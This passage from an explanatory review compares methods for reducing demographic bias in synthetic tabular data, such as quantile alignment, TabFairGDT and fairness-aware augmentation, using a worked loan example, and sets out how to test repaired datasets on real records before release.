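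At each step of removing noise, the program combines several estimates of what the noise is:

estimate = plain + w × [(given outcome − plain) + gate × (given group − plain)]

The weight w controls how strongly the record must match the request. The gate switches off the group's influence wherever it differs too much from the outcome's influence, which limits the damage to realism.

The program keeps the real share of each outcome but, within each outcome, requests equal numbers from every group. For the loan table, it would request 240 approvals and 260 refusals in each group, the same totals as reweighing. A perfect generator would also keep the mix of savings within each of those four sets, so its output would match the reweighed table, including the 20-point gap that returns at a 50% cut-off. A setting from 0 to 10 controls the balance. At 5, the program would request 270 approvals for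 A and 210 for B, leaving a 12-point gap.

Yang and colleagues trained CatBoost models on the synthetic data and tested them on real records from the Adult, COMPAS and Portuguese bank datasets. At full balance, the parity ratio in the predictions averaged 0.684, compared with 0.462 after training on real data. AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.847. The loss was larger in the relationships between columns, where the average error was 18%, compared with 4% for TabSyn, a diffusion model with no fairness correction.

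In *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026) first train a network to compress each record into eight codes and reconstruct the record from them. They then train a diffusion model to refine the reconstruction for a given group. To generate a record, the program picks a group at random, with each group equally likely, then turns random codes into a rough record and refines it in 50 steps.

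Picking groups equally does not guarantee demographic parity, although Nagesh and colleagues claim that it produces parity "by construction". The model still generates the outcome, along with other columns, for each group. The loan table already has 500 people in each group, and a perfect generator of this kind would still produce data in which 60% of A and 36% of B are approved. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the outcome as well as the group.

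Nagesh and colleagues nevertheless report an average parity ratio of 0.702 for FairDiffuseVQVAE on the same three datasets, which they describe as 47% better than FairTabDDPM. But for the bank data and COMPAS, the figures they list for FairTabDDPM are the ones Yang and colleagues published for TabDDPM, which has no fairness correction. FairTabDDPM's correct average is 0.684, so the improvement is under 3%, and FairTabDDPM does better on equalised odds. FairDiffuseVQVAE's AUC averaged only 0.708, and much of its apparent fairness may therefore come from data that predict the outcome badly. Its parity ratio also varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.24.

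### Matching the groups' probabilities

Krchova and colleagues, who work for the synthetic data vendor MOSTLY AI, aim for parity at every cut-off:

P(score ≥ t | group A) = P(score ≥ t | group B), for every t

This holds only when the two groups' scores have the same distribution. Their method, quantile alignment, creates that match before it draws the outcomes:

1. Train an ordinary generator on the real records and use it to produce artificial people.
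2. Train a classifier on the artificial records and use it to give each artificial person a probability of the favourable outcome.
3. Take 100 evenly spaced quantiles of these probabilities in each group. (The 70th percentile, for example, is the value that 70% of the group fall below.)
4. Fit a linear function f that moves the disadvantaged group's quantiles to the other group's.
5. Replace each disadvantaged person's probability p with λf(p) + (1 − λ)p, where λ is the strength of the correction, from 0 to 1.
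6. Draw that person's outcome using the new probability.

In the loan example, f at full strength raises B's probability of approval from 60% to 80% for high savers and from 20% to about 47% for low savers. B's average is then 60%, the same as A's. Nobody in A loses an approval, so total approvals rise from 480 to 600. If the outcome were a scarce resource, such as a college place, the publisher would need another way to keep the total fixed.

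Parity at every cut-off also requires many distinct scores. B has only two, so the distributions still don't match. A model with a 50% cut-off would approve only the high savers, leaving the same 20-point gap. With a more detailed table, a model produces scores across the whole scale, and the distributions can match closely.

Krchova and colleagues tested the method on real records that they had held out. These are the results for XGBoost, a widely used classifier, with the gap averaged over 101 cut-offs:

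| Training data | Adult: gap | Adult: AUC | Dutch census: gap | Dutch census: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.198 | 0.929 | 0.289 | 0.913 |
| Generated, strength 0 | 0.198 | 0.920 | 0.291 | 0.911 |
| Strength 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.917 | 0.215 | 0.909 |
| Strength 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.911 | 0.142 | 0.901 |
| Strength 0.75 | 0.049 | 0.901 | 0.068 | 0.885 |
| Strength 1 | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.018 | 0.862 |

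The first half of the correction removes about half the gap and lowers AUC by 0.009 on Adult and 0.010 on the Dutch census. The second half lowers AUC by a further 0.022 and 0.039, respectively. These results are much better than those of the penalty methods, but they depend on which inputs the models could use.

### Did the models see the sex column?

Krchova and colleagues name two columns they removed from the Adult dataset, and neither is sex. Their results on the Dutch census also suggest that the models used the sex column.

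The share of a group above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, equals the group's average score. The averaged gap is therefore the difference between the groups' average scores, as long as the same group is ahead throughout. A well-calibrated model that uses sex gives men and women average scores equal to their real rates, which on the Dutch census were about 63% and 33%. The expected gap is 0.30, and the four models trained on real data had gaps of 0.288 to 0.293. Without sex, the gap should be smaller unless other columns reveal it. On the loan table, it is 24 points with the group column and 9.6 without. (Adult is less informative, because its relationship column gives many people's sex away.)

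If the models did use sex as an input, the published gaps apply only to users whose models also use it. Quantile alignment raises the probabilities of women but not of men, and a model can't apply that increase without data on sex. On the repaired loan table, a model that uses group and savings has no gap in average scores. A model that uses only savings learns approval rates of 80% and 40%, and its gap falls only from 9.6 points to 8. Using the group column also brings back the legal problem of treating similar applicants differently.

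An outside test also suggests this. *TABFAIRGDT* (Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues, 2025) tested TabularARGN, a later MOSTLY AI generator that also aligns the groups' probabilities. Judging by the paper's notation, the downstream classifier did not receive sex as an input. The gap fell only from 0.188 to 0.144 on the Dutch census. On Adult it fell from 0.178 to 0.071, perhaps because a model can infer sex from the relationship column and so apply the increase to women. The generator and the measure of the gap differ from those in the 2023 paper, so the missing sex column may not explain the whole difference in results.

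### Changing the leaves of a tree

TabFairGDT, the method Panagiotou and colleagues propose, generates data with decision trees. It fills in the protected attribute, which records each person's group, after all the other inputs, and then fills in the outcome. The outcome tree sorts people into final clusters, or leaves, using only the unprotected columns. Each leaf has one probability of the favourable outcome, which applies to both groups.

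The correction first treats the tree as a classifier that predicts each leaf's more common outcome. For every leaf, the program calculates how much a reversed prediction would reduce the parity gap and how much accuracy it would cost. It then selects leaves one at a time, starting with the largest reduction per unit of lost accuracy, until the gap is gone. In the selected leaves, the probability p of a favourable outcome becomes:

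p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ

With λ at 0.3, a probability of 80% becomes 62%. At 0.5 the outcome is a coin toss, and at 1 the probability becomes 20%. (The paper's worked example gives zero for the last case, which does not follow from its own formula.)

The loan table has only two leaves, one for high savers with a 72% approval rate and one for low savers with 24%. Reversing either removes the 20-point gap, but reversing the first reduces accuracy less. Fully reversing it would lower high savers' approval rate to 28%, and a model with a 50% cut-off would then refuse everyone. A larger table has many small leaves, so the program can reverse only those where the disadvantaged group is rare or common enough to affect the gap.

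Panagiotou and colleagues tested TabFairGDT, TabularARGN and TabFairGAN at full strength on real held-out records, using the same kind of classifier for each. The table shows the gap and AUC. The protected attribute is marital status for the bank data and sex for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Real data | TabFairGDT | TabularARGN | TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178, 0.926 | 0.078, 0.906 | 0.071, 0.901 | 0.043, 0.830 |
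| Dutch census | 0.188, 0.896 | 0.062, 0.873 | 0.144, 0.887 | 0.163, 0.883 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.038, 0.931 | 0.025, 0.919 | 0.019, 0.911 | 0.071, 0.716 |
| KDD Census | 0.046, 0.948 | 0.020, 0.935 | 0.035, 0.934 | 0.181, 0.827 |
| Utah census | 0.196, 0.889 | 0.128, 0.870 | 0.136, 0.874 | 0.086, 0.840 |
| Alabama census | 0.111, 0.857 | 0.066, 0.844 | 0.038, 0.838 | 0.025, 0.822 |

TabFairGDT reduced the gap on every dataset, by 48% on average, and lowered AUC by only about 2%, but the results are still far from parity. TabFairGAN reached smaller gaps on three datasets but widened the gap on two.

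Because TabFairGDT changes only the outcome, it keeps the other columns consistent with each other. Panagiotou and colleagues found many women recorded as husbands and men recorded as wives in TabFairGAN's version of the Adult dataset, but none in the version produced by TabFairGDT, their own method.

### Penalties and corrections compared

Corrections at sampling are easier to adjust than fairness penalties in training. To change the strength of the penalty in TabFairGAN or FairFinGAN, a publisher has to repeat at least the second phase of training, which took 30 of 200 epochs (passes through the data) for TabFairGAN on Adult and 50 of 200 for FairFinGAN. With quantile alignment, the publisher only has to draw the outcomes again. A new protected attribute or outcome requires a new classifier but not a new generator.

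That classifier learns from synthetic records, so someone with only a published, unrepaired synthetic table could apply the correction without the bank's help. FairTabDDPM is less flexible because users must choose the protected attributes before training, though they can still change the balance at sampling.

The tree method, TabFairGDT, also trains faster. On a table of 10,000 records and ten columns, Panagiotou and colleagues trained it in about one second on an ordinary processor. TabularARGN took 11 seconds and TabFairGAN took 72, both with a graphics card available.

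Penalties offer a wider choice of fairness targets than the sampling corrections described here, which all aim at overall parity. Overall parity suits a publisher who thinks the whole 24-point gap is unjust. A publisher who regards savings as an admissible reason for part of the gap could use the penalty that Abroshan and colleagues propose, or cut links in a causal graph as DECAF does. FairFinGAN's equalised-odds version is a poor choice for correcting historical bias because it treats the recorded outcomes as correct.

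The evidence favours corrections at sampling, though the margin varies. The comparison by Panagiotou and colleagues is the most useful because it gives both approaches the same test on data about real people and varies the strength of the correction. But they designed one of the methods they compared. The table above also shows the correction only at full strength, whereas Rajabi and Garibay had tuned the weight of TabFairGAN's fairness penalty separately for each dataset.

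### Why the published gaps cannot be ranked

Reading gaps from different papers side by side would be a mistake, because the tests differ in at least three ways:

| Test | Records used for testing | Could models use the group? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajabi and Garibay | Real | Yes, by their definition | Gap in yes-or-no predictions |
| Le Quy and colleagues | Apparently generated | Not stated | Gap in yes-or-no predictions |
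| Yang and colleagues | Real | Not stated | Ratio of the groups' rates |
| Nagesh and colleagues | Real | Not stated | Ratio of the groups' rates |
| Krchova and colleagues | Real | Apparently yes | Gap averaged over 101 cut-offs |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | Real | Apparently no | Gap in yes-or-no predictions |

The ratio of two groups' approval rates and the gap between them can give opposite impressions of the same model. If the rates are 2% and 1%, the ratio is 0.5, which looks bad, but the gap is one percentage point, which looks excellent. The gap can also be small at one cut-off and much larger at another, as in the loan table.

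Ranking these methods by results from separate tests could mislead, even when the tests use the same data. When Panagiotou and colleagues ran TabFairGDT and MOSTLY AI's newer generator on the Dutch census, TabFairGDT left a gap less than half as large. In the developers' separate tests on that census, however, quantile alignment left an average gap of about 0.02, roughly a third of the 0.062 that TabFairGDT left.

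## Adding synthetic cases for under-represented groups

The repairs so far either change the pattern in the bank's records or replace the records. A publisher can also keep every real record and add generated ones for groups that have too few. This helps when unfairness comes from a shortage of examples, so it suits under-representation better than historical bias.

### Filling the four cells

The usual approach divides the table into four cells, one for each combination of group and outcome, and generates new records within each cell. Full balancing adds records until every cell is the size of the largest, which in the loan table is group B's 320 refusals.

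| Cell | Real records | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| A, refused | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| B, approved | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| B, refused | 320 | 0 | 320 |

Adding 280 artificial applicants brings the approval rate to 50% in both groups. If the generator is perfect, this has the same effect as giving the real records larger weights. The approval rate becomes 73% for high savers in both groups, 22% for low savers in A, and 31% for low savers in B. A model with a 50% cut-off therefore makes the same decisions as before.

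Balancing only the outcomes can widen the gap between groups. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) tested this on the Adult income data with SMOTE, a common method that creates a record at a random point between a real record and one of its nearest neighbours. Men make up 86% of Adult's high earners, so most of the new high earners were men too, and a logistic regression's parity gap widened from 0.21 to 0.33. Balancing all four combinations of sex and income and deleting records with suspect labels reduced the gap to 0.03. Accuracy fell from 83% to 73%, which is lower than always predicting a low income, but the model found 71% of the high earners instead of 42%.

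### How a shortage moves the decision boundary

In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) explain when such shortages cause unfairness. They measure equal opportunity by comparing the groups' true positive rates, the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model approves. Their model doesn't use group membership as an input, so a single rule applies to everyone, and the larger cells influence that rule the most.

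One cause is prevalence imbalance, where B has a lower rate of favourable outcomes than A. Adding approved members of B until the rates match raises the log-odds of approval for people with features x by:

log(1 + (R − 1) × s(x))

R is A's odds of approval divided by B's, and s(x) is B's share of approved people with features x. In the loan table, R is 1.5/0.5625, or 2.67, and matching the groups' approval rates would raise B's approvals from 180 to 480. B accounts for a third of approved high savers and half of approved low savers. The approval rate therefore rises from 72% to 80% for high savers and from 24% to 37% for low savers. Neither rate crosses 50%, so the true positive rates stay at 80% for A and 67% for B.

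In a table with more columns, some applicants will score just below the cut-off, and the added approvals can raise them above it. If B is over-represented among those applicants who are labelled as approved, its true positive rate rises more than A's and the gap shrinks.

Group-size imbalance can cause a gap even when both groups have the same approval rate. If B is a small minority and the same features predict approval differently in the two groups, the model mostly learns A's pattern. Adding members of B without changing B's mix of approvals and refusals raises the odds of approval wherever members of B are more likely to be approved than members of A with the same features. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap grows at least in proportion to how far A's share of the data exceeds one half.

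### What full balancing guarantees

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in equal opportunity:

improvement ≥ K × (prevalence term + group-size term + outcome term) − C × √ε

The three terms measure how far the table is from balance, K depends on how many people are near the boundary and how strongly B is over-represented among them, and ε is the generator's error. The theorem needs several conditions:

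- B has a lower approval rate than A, and A's rate is at most 50%.
- A still outnumbers B once extra approvals have brought B up to A's rate.
- B is over-represented among the approved people just below the old boundary, and adding more of B raises the odds there.
- Balancing does not leave A with a lower true positive rate than B.

The loan table fails the first two. Group A's approval rate is 60%, and the extra approvals would give group B 800 members to A's 500.

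The generator's error in each cell is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any event. Ma and colleagues calculate ε by weighting each cell's error by the share of the final table that is generated for that cell, so errors in B's approvals would matter most in the loan example. Because of the square root, even small errors weaken the guarantee considerably. By the paper's definitions, C is at least 11 and the gap cannot shrink by more than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.8%. In the loan example, where 22% of the final table is generated, the average error in the generated records would have to be below 4%.

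SMOTE doesn't necessarily meet any such limit, because it places every synthetic record on a line between two real ones. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, SMOTE falls outside their theory, which therefore doesn't explain the good results they get with it.

If all four cells count equally, the best classifier for the generated balanced data has an error rate at most 2ε higher than that of the best possible classifier. It may still be less accurate on real applicants, whose cells are unequal in size, than a model trained on the original records.

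Generators also have the least data to learn from in thin cells. A thousand new records based on 30 real people contain no new information about anyone else. Simpler generators seem to work better for small groups. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) compared several ways of filling minority cells in four tables and found that a decision-tree generator performed best and ran fastest. *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) compared generators on two healthcare datasets. Random forests reached up to 88% accuracy with BayesBoost, which models conditional probabilities and generates extra cases of under-represented patients, but only 54% to 55% with GANs.

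### Choosing where and how much to add

Even perfect full balancing can leave a gap, because it changes the sizes of the cells and not the people in them. Approved members of B in the loan table still have less savings than approved members of A. Ma and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive method, ACASA, that searches for better amounts:

1. Start with no added records. Split the real data into several parts and hold each out in turn, fitting generators on the rest.
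2. Try adding more records to one cell, or removing some of those already added. Train a model on each version and measure its equal opportunity gap and error rate on the held-out real records.
3. Reject any version whose error rate exceeds that of the unaugmented model by more than a set limit. The comparison is always with the original model, so small losses cannot build up.
4. Accept the version with the smallest gap, provided it improves on the current one by a minimum amount, and repeat.
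5. If no single change qualifies, try nearby combinations of changes, and stop if those fail too.
6. Refit the generators on all the training data and train the final model.

Ma and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 15 features. The training set had 2,000 favourable and 3,000 unfavourable outcomes in group A, and 1,000 favourable and 3,000 unfavourable in group B. The table shows averages over 200 runs of a logistic regression. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that adds more records where cases are hard to classify.

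| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.280 | 61.9% | 0.771 |
| Full balancing, weights only | 0.236 | 73.5% | 0.792 |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% | 0.813 |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 0.206 | 75.8% | 0.816 |
| Adaptive, weights only | 0.167 | 73.1% | 0.806 |
| Adaptive, SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% | 0.821 |
| Adaptive, ADASYN | 0.153 | 75.2% | 0.821 |

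Choosing the amounts well mattered more than generating records. Adaptive weighting, which creates no synthetic data, achieved 84% of the gap reduction that adaptive SMOTE did and left a smaller gap than any form of full balancing. Compared with adaptive weighting, adaptive SMOTE reduced the gap by a further 0.022 and improved accuracy by about two points.

The jump in accuracy from 62% to 75% overstates the improvement, because the balanced training sets were closer to the test set in composition. The test set gave all four cells equal weight, whereas the original training data had twice as many unfavourable outcomes as favourable ones.

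In another simulation, the researchers cut the number of favourable outcomes in B from 1,500 to 30 while keeping the group's size at 3,000. Without augmentation, the gap grew at first but then shrank, because the model began to miss favourable cases in both groups. With augmentation, the results became unstable near the low end of the range, where the generators had only a few dozen examples.

Ma and colleagues used COMPAS as their real data, with men as group A, women as group B and an accuracy limit of 2.5 points. Across 100 random splits, full balancing reduced the average gap. The adaptive method reduced it further with weights, SMOTE and a diffusion model, mostly at its first step. When the researchers also set separate cut-offs for men and women, full balancing sometimes performed worse than no augmentation, while the adaptive versions performed better.

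But the "positive" outcome in this test is reoffending, so the measure compares how often the model correctly flags men and women who were rearrested. A smaller gap may mean that the model flags more women. The measure does not count people wrongly flagged as dangerous, who are the usual concern with COMPAS.

### Why wrong refusals survive

All of this assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose 60 members of B live in a district where nobody from A lives, and all 60 are creditworthy but the bank refused them because of their address. Full balancing bases B's 140 new approvals on the 180 real ones, none of which came from the district. Both groups then have a 50% approval rate and the parity gap is zero, even though the data still contains the 60 wrongful refusals.

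The table still contains 60 refusals and no approvals for the district, so a model that uses postcode will refuse everyone there. In the rest of B, the approval rate rises from 41% to 55%, but the extra approvals go to the kind of people the bank already accepted. The equal opportunity metric leaves out anyone the bank refused, so it won't reveal the problem either.

Balancing can also repeat the mistake in new cases. If B had half as many applicants, with 90 approvals and 160 refusals, the largest cell would be A's 300 approvals, and B would need another 140 refusals to match it. If 30 of the real refusals were wrong, about 26 of the synthetic ones would be too.

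To find biased labels, Chakraborty and colleagues train a model, switch the protected attribute on each record and delete the record if the prediction changes. On the Adult dataset, switching sex changed the prediction for 11% of records. This method would probably miss the 60 people in the district, because their address is enough to get them refused whatever their group.

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically why missing records and wrong labels need different repairs. If records go missing at a rate that depends only on group and outcome, the odds of approval change by the same factor for everyone in a group. Balancing also changes those odds by a single factor, so the right amount of balancing can reverse the change.

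Multiplying every applicant's odds by the same factor does not correct wrong labels. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses half of the people in group B who merit approval. Applicants with a true 90% chance of meriting approval then have a recorded approval rate of 45%, and those with a true 50% chance have a recorded rate of 25%. Recovering the true rates requires multiplying the odds by 11 in the first case and by 3 in the second.

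A classifier can make the right decisions even when its probabilities are wrong. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that reweighting B's approvals until the groups' approval rates match recovers the best classifier if the wrong refusals are random, they are the only bias, and the groups merit approval equally often. The district example does not meet the first condition. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) also derives weights that correct biased labels, but it must assume how the bias arose.

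Blum and Stangl also describe two biases that hide each other. Suppose 800 people in B apply and 200 merit approval, the same 25% as in A. The bank wrongly refuses 100 of the 200, and two-thirds of the records of the other 600 go missing. The table then has 100 approvals and 300 refusals for B, so its approval rate is 25%, just as in A. Equalising the rates changes nothing, and half of the qualified people are still labelled as refused. (A model trained after full balancing could still approve them, but only because full balancing also raises both groups' approval rates to 50%.)

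Training on badly labelled data from a group may be worse than training on no data from that group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group's training data harmed equal opportunity much more than under-representing the group did. Even when only a few labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training could be better than including it.

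Bad labels can also make a worsening model look fairer. In an experiment on celebrity face images, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) raised label corruption from 50% to 75%. The gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

### A medical case with firmer labels

Adding cases is more promising when the label is a confirmed diagnosis rather than someone's past decision. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in slices, the cross-sectional images that make up a chest CT scan. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce slices from a text description of age, sex and diagnosis, and generated 2,000 for each of 20 combinations of these attributes,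 or 40,000 in total.

The table gives the average Matthews correlation coefficient across ten age and sex groups, and the coefficient for the worst-performing group. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Training data for the classifier | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real slices, balanced by diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.20 |
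| 40,000 synthetic and 500 real slices, pooled | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 synthetic and 40,000 real slices, pooled | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Training first on the balanced synthetic slices and then adjusting the classifier on 585 real ones gave the best result for the worst-scoring group. Pooling almost the same data in one round of training did far worse. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the synthetic slices swamped the real ones when pooled, whereas training on the real ones second could correct the generator's errors. Balance also mattered, because when the synthetic slices copied the uneven mix of ages and sexes in the real data, the two-stage classifier had a lower average score than one trained on real slices alone.

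Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold reduction in real data, but their generator had already learned from another 62,829 real slices. The classifiers' test images appear to come from the same set, which could make the synthetic training look better than it is. The balance across ages is also doubtful, because a separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only about a third of the generated slices, and guessing would be right a fifth of the time. A hospital with only 585 slices of its own would need access to a generator trained elsewhere on far more patients.

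## Testing a repaired dataset before release

A repaired table can have no parity gap and still produce models that discriminate, so the publisher has to train models on it and test them on real people's records before release. Users of the table can't run this test later because they don't have the original records.

### The test in six steps

1. Set aside real records before fitting the generator. Angelozzi and Arcolezi use 60% of the records for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. Without this step, the generator may learn from the same people who appear in the test, which makes its models look better than they are. Testing on generated records is worse, because the loan table with shuffled group labels would pass. The tuning records also need to be separate, because a publisher who tries ten strengths of repair and keeps the one that does best on the test records is partly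 selecting for luck.

2. Train several kinds of model on the repaired table, each with and without the protected column. Otherwise the publisher may release a repair that works for only one kind. The closest fair version of the loan table leaves no gap in average scores if the model uses group, but 9.6 points if it doesn't. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, offer a toolkit with seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks.

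3. Score every model on the real records and report AUC next to the gap. Without AUC, the publisher can't tell a fair model from a useless one. Accuracy is a poor substitute. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi applied corrections to a logistic regression on Adult, accuracy fell, but the model also found more of the high earners. Most of the apparent harm disappeared under the F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms.

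4. Plot the gap at every cut-off. A publisher who tests only one will miss gaps that appear when a user picks another.

5. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, and compare each repaired run with an unrepaired run that is otherwise identical, as Golob and colleagues did. Without the pairing, a lucky seed can look like a successful repair. Users will download only one table, so the publisher should also test that exact table.

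6. Report the results for each group and each combination of groups, with the number of people in each. Suppose a model approves 68% of A's men and B's women, but only 28% of A's women and B's men. If the four combinations are equally large, A, B, men and women all have an approval rate of 48%, and separate checks by group and by sex find nothing wrong.

The test set also has to be large enough. With 500 test applicants from each group, chance can move the measured gap by about 6 points either way. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 4,800 applicants from each group, and it may be impossible to find that many for small combinations of groups.

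Running more random seeds does not make up for having few datasets. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used 20,998 matched comparisons to test whether corrections reduce unfairness, but all the comparisons came from four datasets. The resulting tiny p-values are weak evidence of how the same corrections would work on another dataset.

### The gap across cut-offs

The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, for models that use group and savings and have learned each version of the loan table exactly. A negative number means the model favours B.

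| Cut-off | Bank's records | Parity at equal savings | Parity overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50%, neither repair seems to have had any effect. At 25% and 70%, parity at equal savings removes two-thirds of the gap, while overall parity reverses it.

Averaging the gap over all cut-offs can also mislead. For the overall-parity repair, the average is almost exactly zero because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, but the average absolute gap is 15 points. Testers can also compare the scores themselves instead of relying on a single cut-off, as *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (Tiwald and Ebert, 2021) does for models trained on original and repaired data.

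### Useless models with no gap

The zeros at 10% and 90% come from models that approve everybody or refuse everybody. A generator can lead to such models at any cut-off if it gives every record the same outcome, as a private GAN did in 168 of the 360 runs that Golob and colleagues tested. A model trained on such data can predict only that outcome, so its parity gap is zero.

Golob and colleagues traced the failure by changing one part of the generator at a time. Encoding the columns differently reduced the collapses to 1 in 360 runs, and a diffusion model had none. They attribute the collapses to the combination of privacy noise and that GAN's type of discriminator, not to private generation in general.

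Collapsed runs can distort an average because they count as perfectly fair if they are included, and leaving them out makes the method look more reliable than it is. The publisher should report how many runs failed. Angelozzi and Arcolezi report that one correction, which re-encodes the records to hide group membership, occasionally eliminated one of the outcomes in COMPAS, so no model could be trained.

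A table that has lost only part of its predictive value is harder to spot. A simple lottery provides a benchmark. For any model, the lottery picks half the applicants at random and replaces each one's score with that of another randomly chosen applicant. On average, this halves both the parity gap at every cut-off and the model's advantage over guessing (its AUC minus 0.5). Since the lottery needs no generator, a repair should remove a larger share of the gap than of the advantage.

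By this standard, the parity cuts that Golob and colleagues made on Adult did, at best, about as well as a lottery. They removed 51% of the gap and 52% of the advantage with count-based generators, 89% of the gap and 87% of the advantage with GANs, and 84% of the gap and all of the advantage with diffusion models. On the same dataset, the quantile alignment method of Krchova and colleagues removed 93% of the gap but only 7% of the advantage, at least for models that apparently used the sex column.

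### Why average fidelity hides the damage

Publishers often summarise the quality of a synthetic table with an average fidelity score. A common one, used by Golob and colleagues, averages a distance over all pairs of columns. For each pair, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares of each combination of values.

A repair mainly changes the pairs of columns that include the outcome. In a table with d columns, d − 1 of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs include it, a share of 2/d. With 15 columns, that is only 14 of 105 pairs.

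Suppose the loan table had 12 more columns, all unrelated to approval, and a repair gave every applicant the same 48% chance of approval. The distance would be 0.24 for savings and approval, 0.12 for group and approval, and zero for the other 103 pairs of columns. The average distance would be about 0.003, which looks excellent, even though nothing in the table would predict approval any more.

Golob and colleagues report that their cuts changed the average distance by only 0.001 to 0.004, while AUC fell by about 0.07 to 0.15. They describe the table as "essentially as faithful after the cut as before", which is true of the average distance but not of the columns' relationship with the outcome.

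A publisher should instead report each outcome pair separately and say whether the repair was meant to change it. In the next table, savings is an admissible attribute.

| Pair | Should it change? | Parity at equal savings | Same chance for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and approval | Yes | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Savings and approval | No | 0 | 0.24 |
| Average of all 105 pairs | | 0.001 | 0.003 |

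Both averages are tiny, but the savings row shows that one repair kept the legitimate link and the other destroyed it. Even an average over the 14 outcome pairs would be only 0.03 for the second repair, so it is better to list each pair. Checking pairs can also miss patterns across three columns, such as savings mattering more in one group than the other, so the publisher still needs to train and test models.

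### Groups that the generator copies badly

An average over everyone can also hide poor quality for particular groups. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tests whether replacing real data with synthetic data reduces quality by about the same amount for every group. It assumes that the real data are sound and does not try to remove discrimination, so a generator could pass the test while reproducing the bank's entire 24-point gap. For a repaired table, the test makes most sense when applied to data from the same generator run without the repair, or to the relationships that the repair should leave unchanged.

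Andrey and colleagues used nearly 490,000 American census records from five states and divided people into four groups by sex and race. The dataset had about ten times as many white people as Black people. They randomly split the records ten times, using 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Each generator produced 500,000 synthetic records per split. The researchers measured the average distance over pairs of columns within each group. They also trained models to predict income and measured how much AUC fell for each group when the training data were synthetic instead of real.

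These are the results at a moderate level of privacy (ε = 10), with all figures multiplied by 100:

| Generator | Measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Distance | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| | AUC lost | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| PrivBayes | Distance | 5.30 | 5.15 | 14.05 | 13.28 |
| | AUC lost | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| MST | Distance | 7.57 | 6.96 | 16.05 | 16.34 |
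| | AUC lost | 7.89 | 10.37 | 8.05 | 9.97 |

Every generator produced a distance two to four times larger for Black people than for white people. AUC usually fell more for Black people as well, but with MST it fell most for white women. A group's fidelity score is therefore a poor guide to how well models will work for that group.

To find the causes, Andrey and colleagues simulated tables with six yes-or-no columns and two groups. Cutting one group from half of the records to a tenth made the generators copy it less accurately, because small samples give less reliable statistics. Giving one group more complicated relationships between its columns also disadvantaged that group when the generator could represent only simple ones. The two effects added up when both problems were present, and a generator could also select relationships that suited the majority but were too simple for the minority.

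Privacy noise also hurts small groups most, but it cannot be the main cause in the census data. A version of AIM without noise still had a distance of 3.17 for white men and 12.03 for Black men.

Fitting a separate generator to each group reduced the noise-free distance for Black men from 12.03 to 2.98, so most of the error came from fitting one model to all four groups. With MST at ε = 10, separate generators cut the distance for Black men from 16.05 to 7.80 but raised the AUC loss from 8.05 to 15.91. They also reproduce each group's past treatment more closely, so a table with historical bias would still need repair.

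### When the test labels are biased

The hardest problem is that the real records set aside for testing contain the same discrimination as the rest. In the loan example, the test labels are the bank's decisions, so when a model correctly approves a creditworthy member of B whom the bank refused, the approval counts as an error.

Suppose 80% of high savers and 30% of low savers in B deserved loans, the same rates as in A. A model that uses savings and group and a model that uses only savings then both have an AUC of 0.75 for predicting who deserved a loan. When the models are tested on the bank's own decisions, the first model's AUC is 0.04 higher, entirely because it predicts the bank's prejudice.

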